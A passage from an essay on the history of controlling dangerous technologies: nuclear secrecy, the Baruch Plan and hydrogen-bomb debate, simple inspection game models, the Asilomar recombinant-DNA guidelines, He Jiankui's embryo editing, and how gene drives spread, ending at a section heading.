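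In April, Joliot refused to join the agreement to withhold publication. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American account of 1945, attributed the refusal to a single American letter that had been published before everyone had joined. Weart found more reasons in the archives. Joliot's team doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, and thought that if others published first, the French might lose the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected copies of the manuscripts to leak. On 22 April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per split nucleus, and physicists in Britain and Germany soon alerted their governments.

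Szilard changed course that summer. He wrote the letter, which Albert Einstein signed, that encouraged the United States to begin building an atomic bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

Censorship succeeded in 1940, when Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin persuaded American journal editors to send him papers on uranium before printing them. Fermi had already reluctantly withheld his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it a good material for slowing them inside a reactor. German scientists measured carbon's absorption wrongly, turned to a rare form of hydrogen instead and never got enough of it. Secrecy worked among people in one country who expected to fight the same enemy, after it had failed as an agreement among laboratories in several countries, each afraid that another would publish.

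### A project that outlived its reason

In late 1944 an American intelligence mission found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near a bomb. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, left the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, after learning this, but almost everyone else stayed. The war with Japan gave the project a new purpose, it had already cost about two billion dollars, and some officials hoped the bomb would strengthen their position with Moscow. On 1 June 1945 the Interim Committee, which advised the Secretary of War, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning (Nuclear Museum, *The Franck Report*, 2017).

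The bomb was not yet a runaway technology. The people in charge could have stopped the project, but they did not want to.

Seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, tried to change their minds. In *The Franck Report*, Franck, Hughes and colleagues (1945) confirmed that fear of a German bomb had been the main motive for the work. They argued that the United States could keep its lead for only a few years, because scientists elsewhere knew the basic physics and the Soviet Union probably had its own uranium. They warned that without an effective agreement, an arms race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after" the first demonstration.

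The Franck Report advised against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, whether or not international control of nuclear weapons was possible. If control was possible, a surprise attack would destroy the trust it needed, so the United States should first show the bomb to other nations in a desert or on a barren island. If control was impossible, the United States should delay any demonstration, to lengthen its lead before the race began. A weakness of the second argument, which the report partly acknowledged, was that a long secret programme would itself make other countries suspicious. Franck and his colleagues did not know that Soviet spies had already passed on detailed information about the bomb.

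Four physicists who advised the Interim Committee, including Fermi, replied on 16 June that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. The attack on Hiroshima followed on 6 August. Army censors inked out parts of the Chicago scientists' text.

Franck and colleagues had guessed that another country would need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. They also expected that the race would probably lead to nuclear war, which has not happened so far, and nobody adopted their idea of dispersing American cities and industry. Still, few technology forecasts have been as accurate on their central point. But the seven had no authority over the bomb, and the officials in charge of it had different aims.

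### The rivalry game

A simple game shows why two states may build a weapon that both would rather do without. Each state chooses to stop or to build. In each cell below, the first number is the outcome's value to state A and the second is its value to state B.

| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 3 by stopping and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 0 by stopping and 1 by building. Building is better for A in both cases, and the same holds for B, so both build and get 1 each, even though both would prefer the 3 they would get if both stopped. A promise to stop does not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

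Now suppose that they agree to stop, and that each has a probability *p* of detecting secret building by the other in time to respond. If A cheats and B detects it, both build and A gets 1. If B fails to detect it, A gets 4. On average, cheating is worth

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*

Honest stopping has a payoff of 3, so it is at least as good as cheating when *p* is one third or more. Inspection can therefore stabilize a promise that would otherwise be unreliable, even if no one becomes more honest.

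The minimum *p* rises with the payoff from building alone. If that payoff were 10 instead of 4, *p* would have to be at least seven ninths. States therefore need much better inspection for a weapon that could decide a war than for one that gives a slight advantage.

It also rises with distrust. The calculation above assumes that A is sure B is honest. If A instead sees a probability *q* that B is already building in secret, stopping is worth 3(1 − *q*) + *pq* to A, and building is worth (1 − *q*)(4 − 3*p*) + *q*. When *p* is one third, any doubt about B makes building the better choice. When *p* is one half, building is better only if *q* is more than one half. If A is certain that B will build, A should build too, unless detection is also certain.

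Real governments do not have such numbers, and they deal with each other repeatedly, so they have more to lose from breaking an agreement than a single round of the game implies. They still need a way to detect violations. So do companies, including AI developers, that would each slow down if they could verify that the others were doing the same.

### Inspection and the Baruch Plan

A board of consultants led by David Lilienthal wrote the first serious American plan for controlling nuclear weapons. Its members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had headed the Los Alamos bomb laboratory during the war. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, which the government published in March 1946, says that the board began by studying inspection and unanimously concluded that inspection alone could not work. The report calls national rivalry "the heart of the difficulty".

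Making reactor fuel takes much the same steps as making explosive for a bomb, so an inspector at a nuclear plant would have to judge what its owners intended to do with the product. The board cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for one plant that enriched uranium by diffusion. They would have to question people of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably students. Few good scientists would want such a job, and those who took it would fall behind the people they were watching. The board also saw that suspicion leads to more suspicion, because a state that expects others to cheat has a reason to cheat first. In the game, *p* would start low and fall as technology advanced, while *q* rose.

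The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed taking the dangerous work away from nations. An international authority would own the uranium mines and run the plants that made bomb material. Countries could still do most research and run safer reactors under licence. If a government opened its own uranium mine, the mine would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would no longer have to prove intent. Other countries could treat the mine as a "red light". The authority's staff would also know what a hidden plant might look like, because they would run the most advanced ones themselves.

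The plan would have hastened the end of the American monopoly, as it acknowledged. But it was a clever way to raise *p*, and it also required danger signals to come early enough for other countries to act.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom President Truman had chosen as his delegate, presented a revised version to the United Nations in June. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept the international authority but added punishment for violators, and insisted that no great power could veto it. His reason was that a state that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, perhaps much sooner if it had prepared in secret, which left little time for debate. To the Soviet Union, giving up the veto meant accepting punishment by a majority it expected to side with the United States. Time's *Faces to the Sun* reported that delegates privately called the veto clause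 "unrealistic".

The order of the steps was just as hard to settle. Baruch offered that the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the control system was working. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed a treaty to ban the weapons and destroy existing stocks. Each side was asking the other to accept the worst outcome in the table during the transition. Under the American plan the Soviet Union would have had to give up its programme while the United States still had bombs, and under the Soviet plan the United States would have disarmed before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

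The Soviet position shifted after a scientific adviser warned that it looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification. In November Stalin approved a call for international inspection bodies, as documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show. The call was probably aimed more at public opinion than meant as an offer. In August 1945 Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build the bomb. At the end of 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the American proposals and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council kept the plan from going further. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin understood Truman would not give up his.

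Better verification was necessary for an agreement in 1946, but it was not sufficient. If Gromyko was right, *q* was close to one on both sides and no inspection scheme could have rescued the talks. American support for international control was not very solid either. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) concludes from this period that radical schemes for control can attract broad support that is nonetheless "tenuous and cynical".

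### The hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, some American scientists and politicians called for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, then known as the Super. An atomic bomb would ignite deuterium, a cheap form of hydrogen, and adding more deuterium would make a bigger explosion. Advocates expected the Super to be up to a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb.

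The General Advisory Committee (1949), the scientific advisers to the US Atomic Energy Commission, met in October under Oppenheimer. All eight members present opposed an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb, then called the Super, even though they gave it a better than even chance of success within five years. They still recommended making more atomic bombs, including ones for the battlefield.

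They objected first that no military target needed an explosion as large as the Super's, so using it would mean deciding to kill civilians in vast numbers. Six of the eight warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide". They also worried about the radioactivity from even a few large explosions. They answered the argument that the Soviet Union might build one anyway by saying that an American programme would not deter it from trying, and that the United States could retaliate for an attack about as effectively with its existing atomic bombs.

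This last reply is that the game's payoffs are wrong. Suppose being the only side without the Super is worth 2 to the United States instead of 0, because its atomic bombs still deter attack. Then if the Soviet Union builds, the United States gets 2 by stopping and 1 by building, so building is no longer always the better choice. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) rejected that valuation, calling sole Soviet possession "intolerable", and added that American restraint would not prevent anyone else from developing the weapon.

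Six of the advisers wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally, while Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other nations to join in a pledge. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors, because nobody could be confident of a design without testing it, and other countries could probably detect a test from a distance. Not needing inspectors was an advantage over 1946, though a test would give warning only late in a rival's programme.

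Lilienthal (1949) informed Truman in *Development of a "Super" Bomb* that the Atomic Energy Commission itself had split three to two. Three commissioners opposed development for the time being. The other two wanted to try secret talks with Moscow first and build the bomb if those failed. Commissioner Henry Smyth pointed out that a decision to refrain was easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead at full speed, an idea that Collingridge later made into a general rule.

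On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* that work would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. According to Gordon Arneson, a State Department official who had worked on the question, Truman asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb, and decided to go ahead when they said yes. An essay in The New York Review of Books notes that neither government had ever raised the matter with the other.

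Formally, the United States had only begun to find out whether the weapon was feasible. The paper that led to the National Security Council's *NSC 68*, a review of American strategy that Truman ordered the same day, raised the question of whether such a programme would prejudge the larger decisions that followed. The programme largely did prejudge them, because the only way to test the weapon's feasibility was to build and explode one.

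In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York later tried to work out what the United States would have lost through restraint. He compared the real tests with two imagined histories in which the United States followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union went ahead anyway. In reality, the United States exploded its first true hydrogen device in November 1952, and the Soviet Union followed in November 1955. A smaller Soviet bomb tested in 1953 used some fusion, but the United States had already tested a fission bomb about as powerful.

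In the worse of the two histories, the Soviet Union still succeeds in November 1955, but the 1953 test alarms the United States into a programme that succeeds between September 1955 and April 1956. A lead of a few months for either country would have mattered little, since building a large stock of weapons takes several years after a first test. In the history that York thought more likely, the Soviet Union takes until 1957 or 1958 because it has neither the stimulus of the American success nor clues from the fallout. He thought the chance that restraint would have led to an agreement was much less than 50%, but that the risk was small enough to take.

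Soviet weapons scientists have since denied that they learned anything useful from the fallout. Their denial weakens the second history but not the first, which already assumes that the Soviet programme is not delayed. York's weakest assumption is perhaps that American leaders would have stayed calm if the Soviet Union had tested first.

### Whether competition decides which technologies exist

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe generalises this pattern. Societies differ in the technologies they adopt and in how they organise themselves around them. Those whose choices bring wealth and military power tend to expand or be copied, while the rest must adapt or risk defeat. Over long periods, competition therefore pushes societies towards certain technologies, whatever their members want. Dafoe calls this "military-economic adaptationism".

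Unlike Ellul's thesis, this explanation does not assume that technology obeys laws of its own. It also has limits. Dafoe argues that scale matters, because a direction becomes visible when comparing many states over centuries, whereas someone who studies one laboratory over a few years will see choices and accidents. The explanation also leaves people more room to choose where competition is weak.

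The philosopher Nick Bostrom's bolder "technology completion conjecture" holds that people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology makes possible, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg tests the conjecture against attempts at restraint. A 1977 convention banned the hostile use of weather modification, and military weather control remains unrealised. States banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before anyone had used them in battle. Most countries have also given up chemical and biological weapons.

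These cases are weaker evidence than they first seem because states gave up little. Cloud seeding was unreliable, and few armies badly wanted lasers that blind people. Biological weapons are a better test because some states did want them. The 1972 treaty banning them had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history after signing it, as the game predicts when *p* is close to zero. But most other members seem to have kept their word, which the game predicts only if they thought the weapons were worth little to them.

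Testing Dafoe's theory requires measuring the strength of competition beforehand. Otherwise its defenders can explain every case of restraint by saying that competition must have been weak. That may be true, but if they can always say it, no case could disprove the theory. The hydrogen bomb poses a different problem. If York is right, the United States could have waited several years without harm, so it was Truman's fear of competition that forced the decision, rather than competition itself. Because governments act long before a rival could eliminate them, the pressure Dafoe describes is stronger than the actual danger, and information and reassurance can reduce it.

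### What control achieved

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them around 1990. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan began work towards a bomb and gave it up.

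The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, is the main legal barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons. The five countries that had tested a weapon by then may keep theirs but promise to negotiate towards disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire any, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. Nearly every country belongs, but India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

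Inspection under the treaty has improved in response to failure. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a secret weapons programme at undeclared sites. The agency then drew up a stronger, voluntary agreement that gives inspectors access to such sites. Argentina and Brazil, which had each feared the other's nuclear programme, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other. Their case is about as close as any in history to the two-state game with a high enough *p*.

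The treaty deserves only part of the credit for limiting proliferation. Sandberg holds that non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on law, and was possible only because bombs need rare materials and specialised plants. The United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to stop developing nuclear weapons, and protected several allies that might otherwise have wanted their own. Kennedy's prediction was also a warning, and may have helped prevent what he predicted. Still, the number of nuclear states has grown very slowly over eighty years, which counts against any simple reading of Dafoe.

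The countries that already had the weapons accepted much less control. By the mid-1980s there were about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the world, nearly all of them American or Soviet. Treaties and the end of the Cold War helped bring the total down to about 12,000. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range forces, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023 but said it would respect the limits.

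In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. President Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension. New START expired on 5 February 2026 with no replacement, so any restraint since then has been voluntary. A successor will probably be harder to negotiate, because China has been enlarging its arsenal quickly and the United States wants it to accept limits too.

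## Genetic engineering: from a voluntary halt to the first edited babies

In 1974 biologists agreed to hold back experiments that might be dangerous, and as far as anyone knows they all kept to the agreement. Szilard's physicists had not managed this. In 2018 a biologist in Shenzhen edited the genes of human embryos and twins were born, although leading scientific academies had called such a step irresponsible. By then the tools were cheap and far more people could use them.

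### The halt of 1974

Recombinant DNA is DNA joined from different organisms. By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, working in California, had a simple method for making it. An enzyme cuts DNA at a particular sequence and leaves ends that stick to any other piece cut by the same enzyme. A biologist can use the method to splice a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide, and then grow as many copies of the gene as needed.

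In 1971 Paul Berg of Stanford University was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into the bacterium *E. coli*, strains of which live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a virologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned him to ask what would happen if the bacteria escaped and colonised people, and Berg postponed the experiment.

Boyer and Cohen's method made such experiments much easier, so a private decision by one laboratory was no longer enough. In July 1974, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked biologists everywhere to defer two types of experiment until someone had tried to evaluate the hazards. One would give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to make toxins, where no such strains existed in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause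 tumours, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Boyer and Cohen were among the letter's eleven signatories.

They asked for a limited halt. It left most of molecular biology unaffected and was meant to last only until an international meeting could discuss the risks. That meeting took place seven months later.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. They were there to review the science and discuss how to deal with its potential biohazards, according to Berg, Baltimore and colleagues in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*. Because nobody could say how large the hazards were, the participants agreed to sort experiments by estimated risk and require stronger containment for the riskier ones.

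The participants set four levels of containment. At the lowest, researchers would wear laboratory coats and keep food out of the room. At the highest, they would work behind airlocks, shower on the way out and treat the air and waste before releasing them. Joining DNA from bacteria that already exchange genes in nature required only the lowest level, while work with animal-virus DNA required the second highest. The participants agreed to put off some experiments entirely, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous microbes.

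The South African-born biologist Sydney Brenner championed a second barrier, the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. If the two barriers fail independently, their probabilities of failure multiply. For example, if one bacterium in a million escapes the building and one in a hundred million of those can survive and pass on its foreign DNA, only about one in a hundred trillion does both. A laboratory could therefore be fairly safe even if its physical containment was imperfect and its staff made mistakes.

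In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for much of the country's biology, issued binding guidelines for the researchers it funded. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* describes the meeting's containment rules as the model for these guidelines. For some work, the NIH required a weakened host in which no more than one cell in a hundred million could maintain the foreign DNA under test conditions. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama spent more than a year breeding such a host.

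The NIH relaxed the rules from the end of 1978, and by the early 1980s most recombinant experiments needed only ordinary precautions. Some evidence supported the change. Experts who met in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* had lost so many of the traits it would need to live in the gut that biologists could not easily turn it into an epidemic germ. Malcolm Martin and Wallace Rowe of the NIH then did an experiment much like those the Berg letter had warned about. They put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, gave them to mice, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus.

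In Collingridge's terms, the guidelines were corrigible. Strict rules slowed researchers somewhat, but the NIH could loosen them in stages as it learned more. If it had started with loose rules and they had proved inadequate, it might not have been able to recall the bacteria.

### Why the halt held, and what its critics say

Few laboratories in 1974 had the enzymes and skills for the work, and their heads mostly knew one another. Most of the laboratories depended on public grants, which an agency could withdraw. Parson gives similar reasons in *Social Control of Technological Risks*. A scientist who broke the halt would have had trouble publishing the result or getting the next grant.

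The timing was also fortunate. The *Summary statement of the Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA molecules* (1975) notes that the techniques had no practical application yet, so no company had a product to defend. Boyer co-founded Genentech, the first big company to use recombinant DNA, in April 1976. The NIH guidelines did not bind private firms, though the firms generally said they would follow them. Congress debated several bills to extend the rules to everyone but passed none.

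The guidelines required strict containment for work with human genes but did not cover DNA that chemists had built from scratch. Genentech benefited from this gap without breaking the rules. It and its partners used synthetic DNA to make human insulin in 1978, while a rival Harvard team using natural DNA had to borrow a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a military research site in England.

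One complaint about Asilomar is that scientists decided which questions mattered. Senator Edward Kennedy objected that they were making public policy in private. The organisers kept biological weapons and the genetic alteration of human beings off the agenda. Defenders of that choice say a broader meeting would have agreed on nothing in four days, which may well be true, but the omission of weapons looks bad in hindsight. Soviet biologists attended while their government was building up the secret weapons programme described in the previous section. The programme later engineered antibiotic-resistant germs, which is close to the first experiment the Berg letter asked everyone to defer.

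Outsiders would probably have handled the subject competently. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the riskier recombinant work at Harvard and MIT and appointed a board of residents to study it. The board heard experts on both sides for months and then recommended letting the work proceed, with a few safeguards beyond the NIH's.

A further criticism is that the good outcome is given too much weight. No recombinant organism from a laboratory has caused an epidemic, but Parson allows that this may have been luck. Suppose one expert in 1975 put the chance of disaster at one in ten and another put it at one in a million. The first would have been 90 per cent sure of a good outcome and the second almost 100 per cent sure, so a good outcome barely helps to tell which of them was right. Decades of experiments since then are strong evidence that ordinary recombinant work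 is safe, but much weaker evidence that the people at Asilomar had good grounds for thinking so.

### He Jiankui

In 2012 biologists showed how to use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to edit genes. A short strand of RNA guides an enzyme called Cas9 to a matching stretch of DNA, which the enzyme cuts. The cell often repairs the cut imperfectly, which can disable the gene. Older methods needed a new protein for each target, which took specialists months to make. With CRISPR a researcher needs only a new piece of RNA, which is cheap and can be ordered by post.

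Biologists call the editing of embryos heritable editing because the child may pass the change to descendants, whereas editing cells in a patient's body affects only that patient. Scientific academies from the United States, Britain and China held a summit on the subject in Washington in December 2015. David Baltimore, who had signed the Berg letter, chaired it. The organisers declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" that the particular use was appropriate.

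They did not assign anyone to decide when those conditions had been met. In 2017 a report from the American academies set out strict criteria for possible trials but did not include the consensus requirement. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at the Southern University of Science and Technology in Shenzhen, later cited that report as support for his work.

He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls at the second summit, in Hong Kong in November 2018 (Foong, 2025, *Call for a 10-Year Moratorium on Heritable Human Genome Editing*). He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and used CRISPR on their embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that the virus usually needs to enter cells. Some people naturally inherit two copies of CCR5 with the same 32 DNA letters missing, which makes them highly resistant to most strains of HIV.

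The edits gave both twins new changes that nobody had studied, rather than that natural version. One girl seems to have kept a working copy of the gene, so she may have no protection against HIV. The twins had little need for that protection, because clinics could already wash sperm to keep a father's HIV from reaching the child. A third edited child was born to another couple in 2019.

Several scientists outside China knew at least part of the plan. Craig Mello, an American Nobel laureate who advised one of He's companies, learned of the pregnancy in April 2018 and replied that he disapproved. Stanford University later investigated faculty members who had been in contact with He and found that they had raised serious concerns with him. None of them raised a public alarm, and it wasn't obvious whom they should have told. In 1971, a single critical telephone call had persuaded Berg to stop.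 He Jiankui heard similar objections but was able to continue because, according to Chinese investigators, he had raised his own money and evaded supervision.

China had forbidden pregnancies with edited embryos in 2003, but only in guidelines without criminal penalties. In December 2019 a Shenzhen court convicted He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally, found that his team had forged ethical-review documents, and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan. Two colleagues received lighter sentences. Since March 2021, implanting an edited embryo has itself been a crime in China, with a penalty of up to seven years in prison.

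### The position in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025, the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy and the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy (ISCT) called for a ten-year worldwide moratorium on heritable editing (Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, *Leading Gene and Cell Therapy Organizations Call for a 10-year Moratorium*, 2025). ISCT (2025) cited the lack of evidence on safety, the small number of patients who would need the technique while other therapies are improving, and the absence of ethical agreement. The call has no legal force (BioNews, *International call for moratorium on genome editing of the human germline*). Many of the Alliance's members develop treatments for people who are already born, so they have a commercial reason to keep their field clear of scandal, though that doesn't make their argument wrong.

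There is a strong argument that few couples need embryo editing. When both parents carry one faulty copy of the cystic fibrosis gene, each embryo has a 75 per cent chance of escaping the disease, and a clinic can test embryos and choose a healthy one. Only in exceptionally rare couples would every embryo inherit a disorder, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). Doctors can also increasingly treat the child after birth. The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) reports that in 2025 a baby with a potentially lethal genetic disorder recovered after receiving a customised set of gene-editing molecules. Such patients can still pass the mutation on to their own children, which favours editing embryos, but most of them could also avoid this through embryo testing.

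The technique has improved since 2018. Researchers at Columbia University have used base editing, which changes single letters of DNA without cutting both strands, in human embryos. Moran reports in *Columbia researchers use base editing to modify human embryo genome* that this avoids the chromosome damage the older method caused. Base editing can still introduce unwanted mutations. The problem of checking the result is harder to solve, because a clinic can test a few cells from an embryo, but testing all of them would destroy it. Wits University gives the example of an edit meant to prevent liver disease, which might fail if the cells it missed went on to form the liver.

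Companies have nevertheless begun to pursue heritable editing openly. In August 2025 the entrepreneur Cathy Tie told NPR (2025) about a new firm, Manhattan Project, whose name was meant to suggest the scale of its mission to end genetic disease. The firm, soon renamed Manhattan Genomics, and a Californian competitor, Bootstrap Bio, closed within months because of money troubles and internal conflict, according to a WIRED article republished by the Center for Genetics and Society. Tie founded a successor, Origin Genomics, in March 2026. By September it was testing its repair technique on cells in New York, Stein (2026) reports in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

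The Wall Street Journal reported that a third company, Preventive, was working towards a first edited baby and might experiment abroad. Preventive denied this and said it does only pre-clinical research, according to NewsNation's *Genetically engineered babies*. The scientific societies repeated their call in November 2025, and ISCT's *Global Scientific Consortium Re-affirms Position on Human Heritable Genome Editing* (2025) rejects the claim that the technology is ready.

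No country explicitly permits heritable editing by law, and in a 2020 survey Françoise Baylis and colleagues counted 75 countries that prohibit it. In the most recent ban, Japan's parliament outlawed implanting edited embryos in July 2026, with penalties of up to ten years in prison and ten million yen, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan enacts bill to regulate gene-edited 'designer babies'* (2026). Basic research stays legal, but researchers must submit their plans and wait 60 days. South Africa's research ethics council withdrew a section on heritable editing from its 2024 guidelines after protests, and a national meeting in October 2026 ended without a decision on whether to allow it.

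The American rule is unusually indirect. Since late 2015 Congress has used its annual spending laws to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. A separate clause bars federal money for research that harms or destroys embryos, but private laboratories may still do such research. The NIH therefore cannot use the power to withdraw grants, which helped the 1974 halt to hold. According to the Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against heritable editing, Tie has pointed to state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal ban. Legislators wrote most of those laws for seriously ill patients, so it is far from clear that they would cover an embryo.

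### Many hands

Diffusion weakens control even if each new actor is as careful as the old ones. Suppose each of *n* laboratories has a probability *p* of doing something that the others have agreed not to do, and that they decide independently. All of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one proceeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Number of actors | If *p* is 1 in 100 | If *p* is 1 in 1,000 |
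|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 500 | 99% | 39% |

For 500 actors to pose the same overall risk as ten, each one's chance of proceeding would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,000. The risk also grows with time. If the 1 per cent is a yearly chance, ten laboratories over ten years carry the same risk as a hundred laboratories in one year, which makes a long moratorium hard to maintain.

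*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016), by the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, explains how a harmful experiment can go ahead without anyone being reckless. Suppose an experiment would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1 on some scale. Five well-meaning laboratories each estimate its value, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each goes ahead if its own estimate is above zero, which happens about 16 per cent of the time. The chance that at least one of the five goes ahead is about 58 per cent. If all five followed a majority vote instead, the chance of the experiment going ahead would be about 3 per cent.

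When each actor can proceed alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody, and that actor is also the most likely to have made a mistake. The paper recommends that actors defer to the group by pooling their evidence, voting or following a common rule. A scientist who cannot consult the others can still ask why none of them has already done the experiment.

The unilateralist's curse only partly describes He Jiankui's case, because it assumes honest error and his team forged documents. Deferring to the group can also be a mistake. In 1971 Britain's Medical Research Council refused to fund Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe's work on in vitro fertilisation, partly on ethical grounds, and prominent scientists opposed it. The two continued with private money, and the first IVF baby was born in 1978. Bostrom and his co-authors accept that a lone actor is sometimes right, but argue that a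 policy of acting alone does worse on average when the actors share the same aims.

Both calculations leave out the ties between actors. If 500 laboratories all depended on one funder with a 1 per cent chance of allowing the experiment, the overall chance would be 1 per cent instead of 99. Shared norms, journals and laws have a similar effect. What happens to one actor also influences the rest, and He's prison sentence was presumably a warning.

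The record suggests that these ties matter a great deal. Nobody has publicly reported another edited baby since the third from He Jiankui's experiment. If 500 clinics and laboratories had each had an independent 1 per cent chance of producing one every year since 2018, another case would have been practically certain. Either very few of them want to edit embryos for pregnancy, which is plausible because embryo testing works well, or norms and laws are holding most of them back.

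Whether at least one actor goes ahead also matters more for some technologies than for others. A single clinic that edits an embryo may harm a child and that child's descendants, but other clinics can still refrain, and the harm would grow roughly with the number of edited children. With mirror life, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, a single release might be enough to cause widespread harm. For embryo editing, it matters more whether one birth leads to many, which depends on whether there are enough private investors and paying parents to replace the public funders who once kept the field united.

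## Gene drives and mirror life: organisms that could spread by themselves

A gene drive is a genetic element that spreads itself through a wild population. A single release could carry it across a continent, so other people cannot avoid it by declining to use it, as clinics can with embryo editing. Mirror bacteria, which do not exist yet, might spread even further. Collingridge warned that technologies become harder to control once they are established. Both of these could be impossible to control after release, so nearly all the useful decisions have to come first.

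### How a gene drive spreads

An animal normally passes each of its two copies of a gene to about half its offspring. A gene drive biases this inheritance. In an animal that received the drive from only one parent, the drive cuts the matching chromosome and the cell repairs the cut by copying the drive into it, so nearly all the offspring inherit the drive. Some natural genetic elements also break the usual rules of inheritance, and one of them spread through the world's wild fruit flies during the twentieth century. In 2003, Austin Burt of Imperial College London proposed engineering such elements to control pests, and CRISPR made the idea practical about ten years later.

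Let *q* be the drive's frequency, meaning its share of all the copies of that stretch of DNA in the population, and let *c* be the share of cases in which it copies itself. If animals mate at random, a fraction *q*² have two copies of the drive and a fraction 2*q*(1 − *q*) have one. Those with one copy pass it to (1 + *c*)/2 of their offspring instead of half. In the next generation the frequency is therefore

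*q*′ = *q*² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)(1 + *c*)/2 = *q* + *cq*(1 − *q*)

An ordinary gene has a *c* of zero, so its frequency stays the same. The table shows what happens when *c* is 0.95 and the drive does not harm its carriers.

| Generation | Starting at 1% | Starting at 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24.6% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 7.6% |
| 15 | over 99.9% | 88% |
| 17 | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

A release a hundred times smaller reaches the same point only seven generations later, and a generation of malaria mosquitoes takes about a month or less. A few escaped insects could therefore have much the same effect as a planned campaign, although a very small group might die out by chance first.

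Most drives harm their carriers to some degree. Suppose that animals with one copy have a fraction *s* fewer offspring. While the drive is rare, its frequency multiplies by about (1 + *c*)(1 − *s*) each generation, so it spreads as long as *s* is below *c*/(1 + *c*). With *c* at 0.95, that limit is 49 per cent. Natural selection would quickly remove an ordinary gene that reduced its carriers' offspring by nearly half, but a drive with the same effect could still spread.

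People could use a gene drive to push a harmful trait through a species. *Identifying Transgenic Approaches to Mitigate Vector Transmission of Malaria by Anopheles gambiae*, a July 2026 review, distinguishes drives that reduce mosquito numbers from drives that replace the mosquitoes with ones that cannot transmit malaria.

### From cages to West Africa

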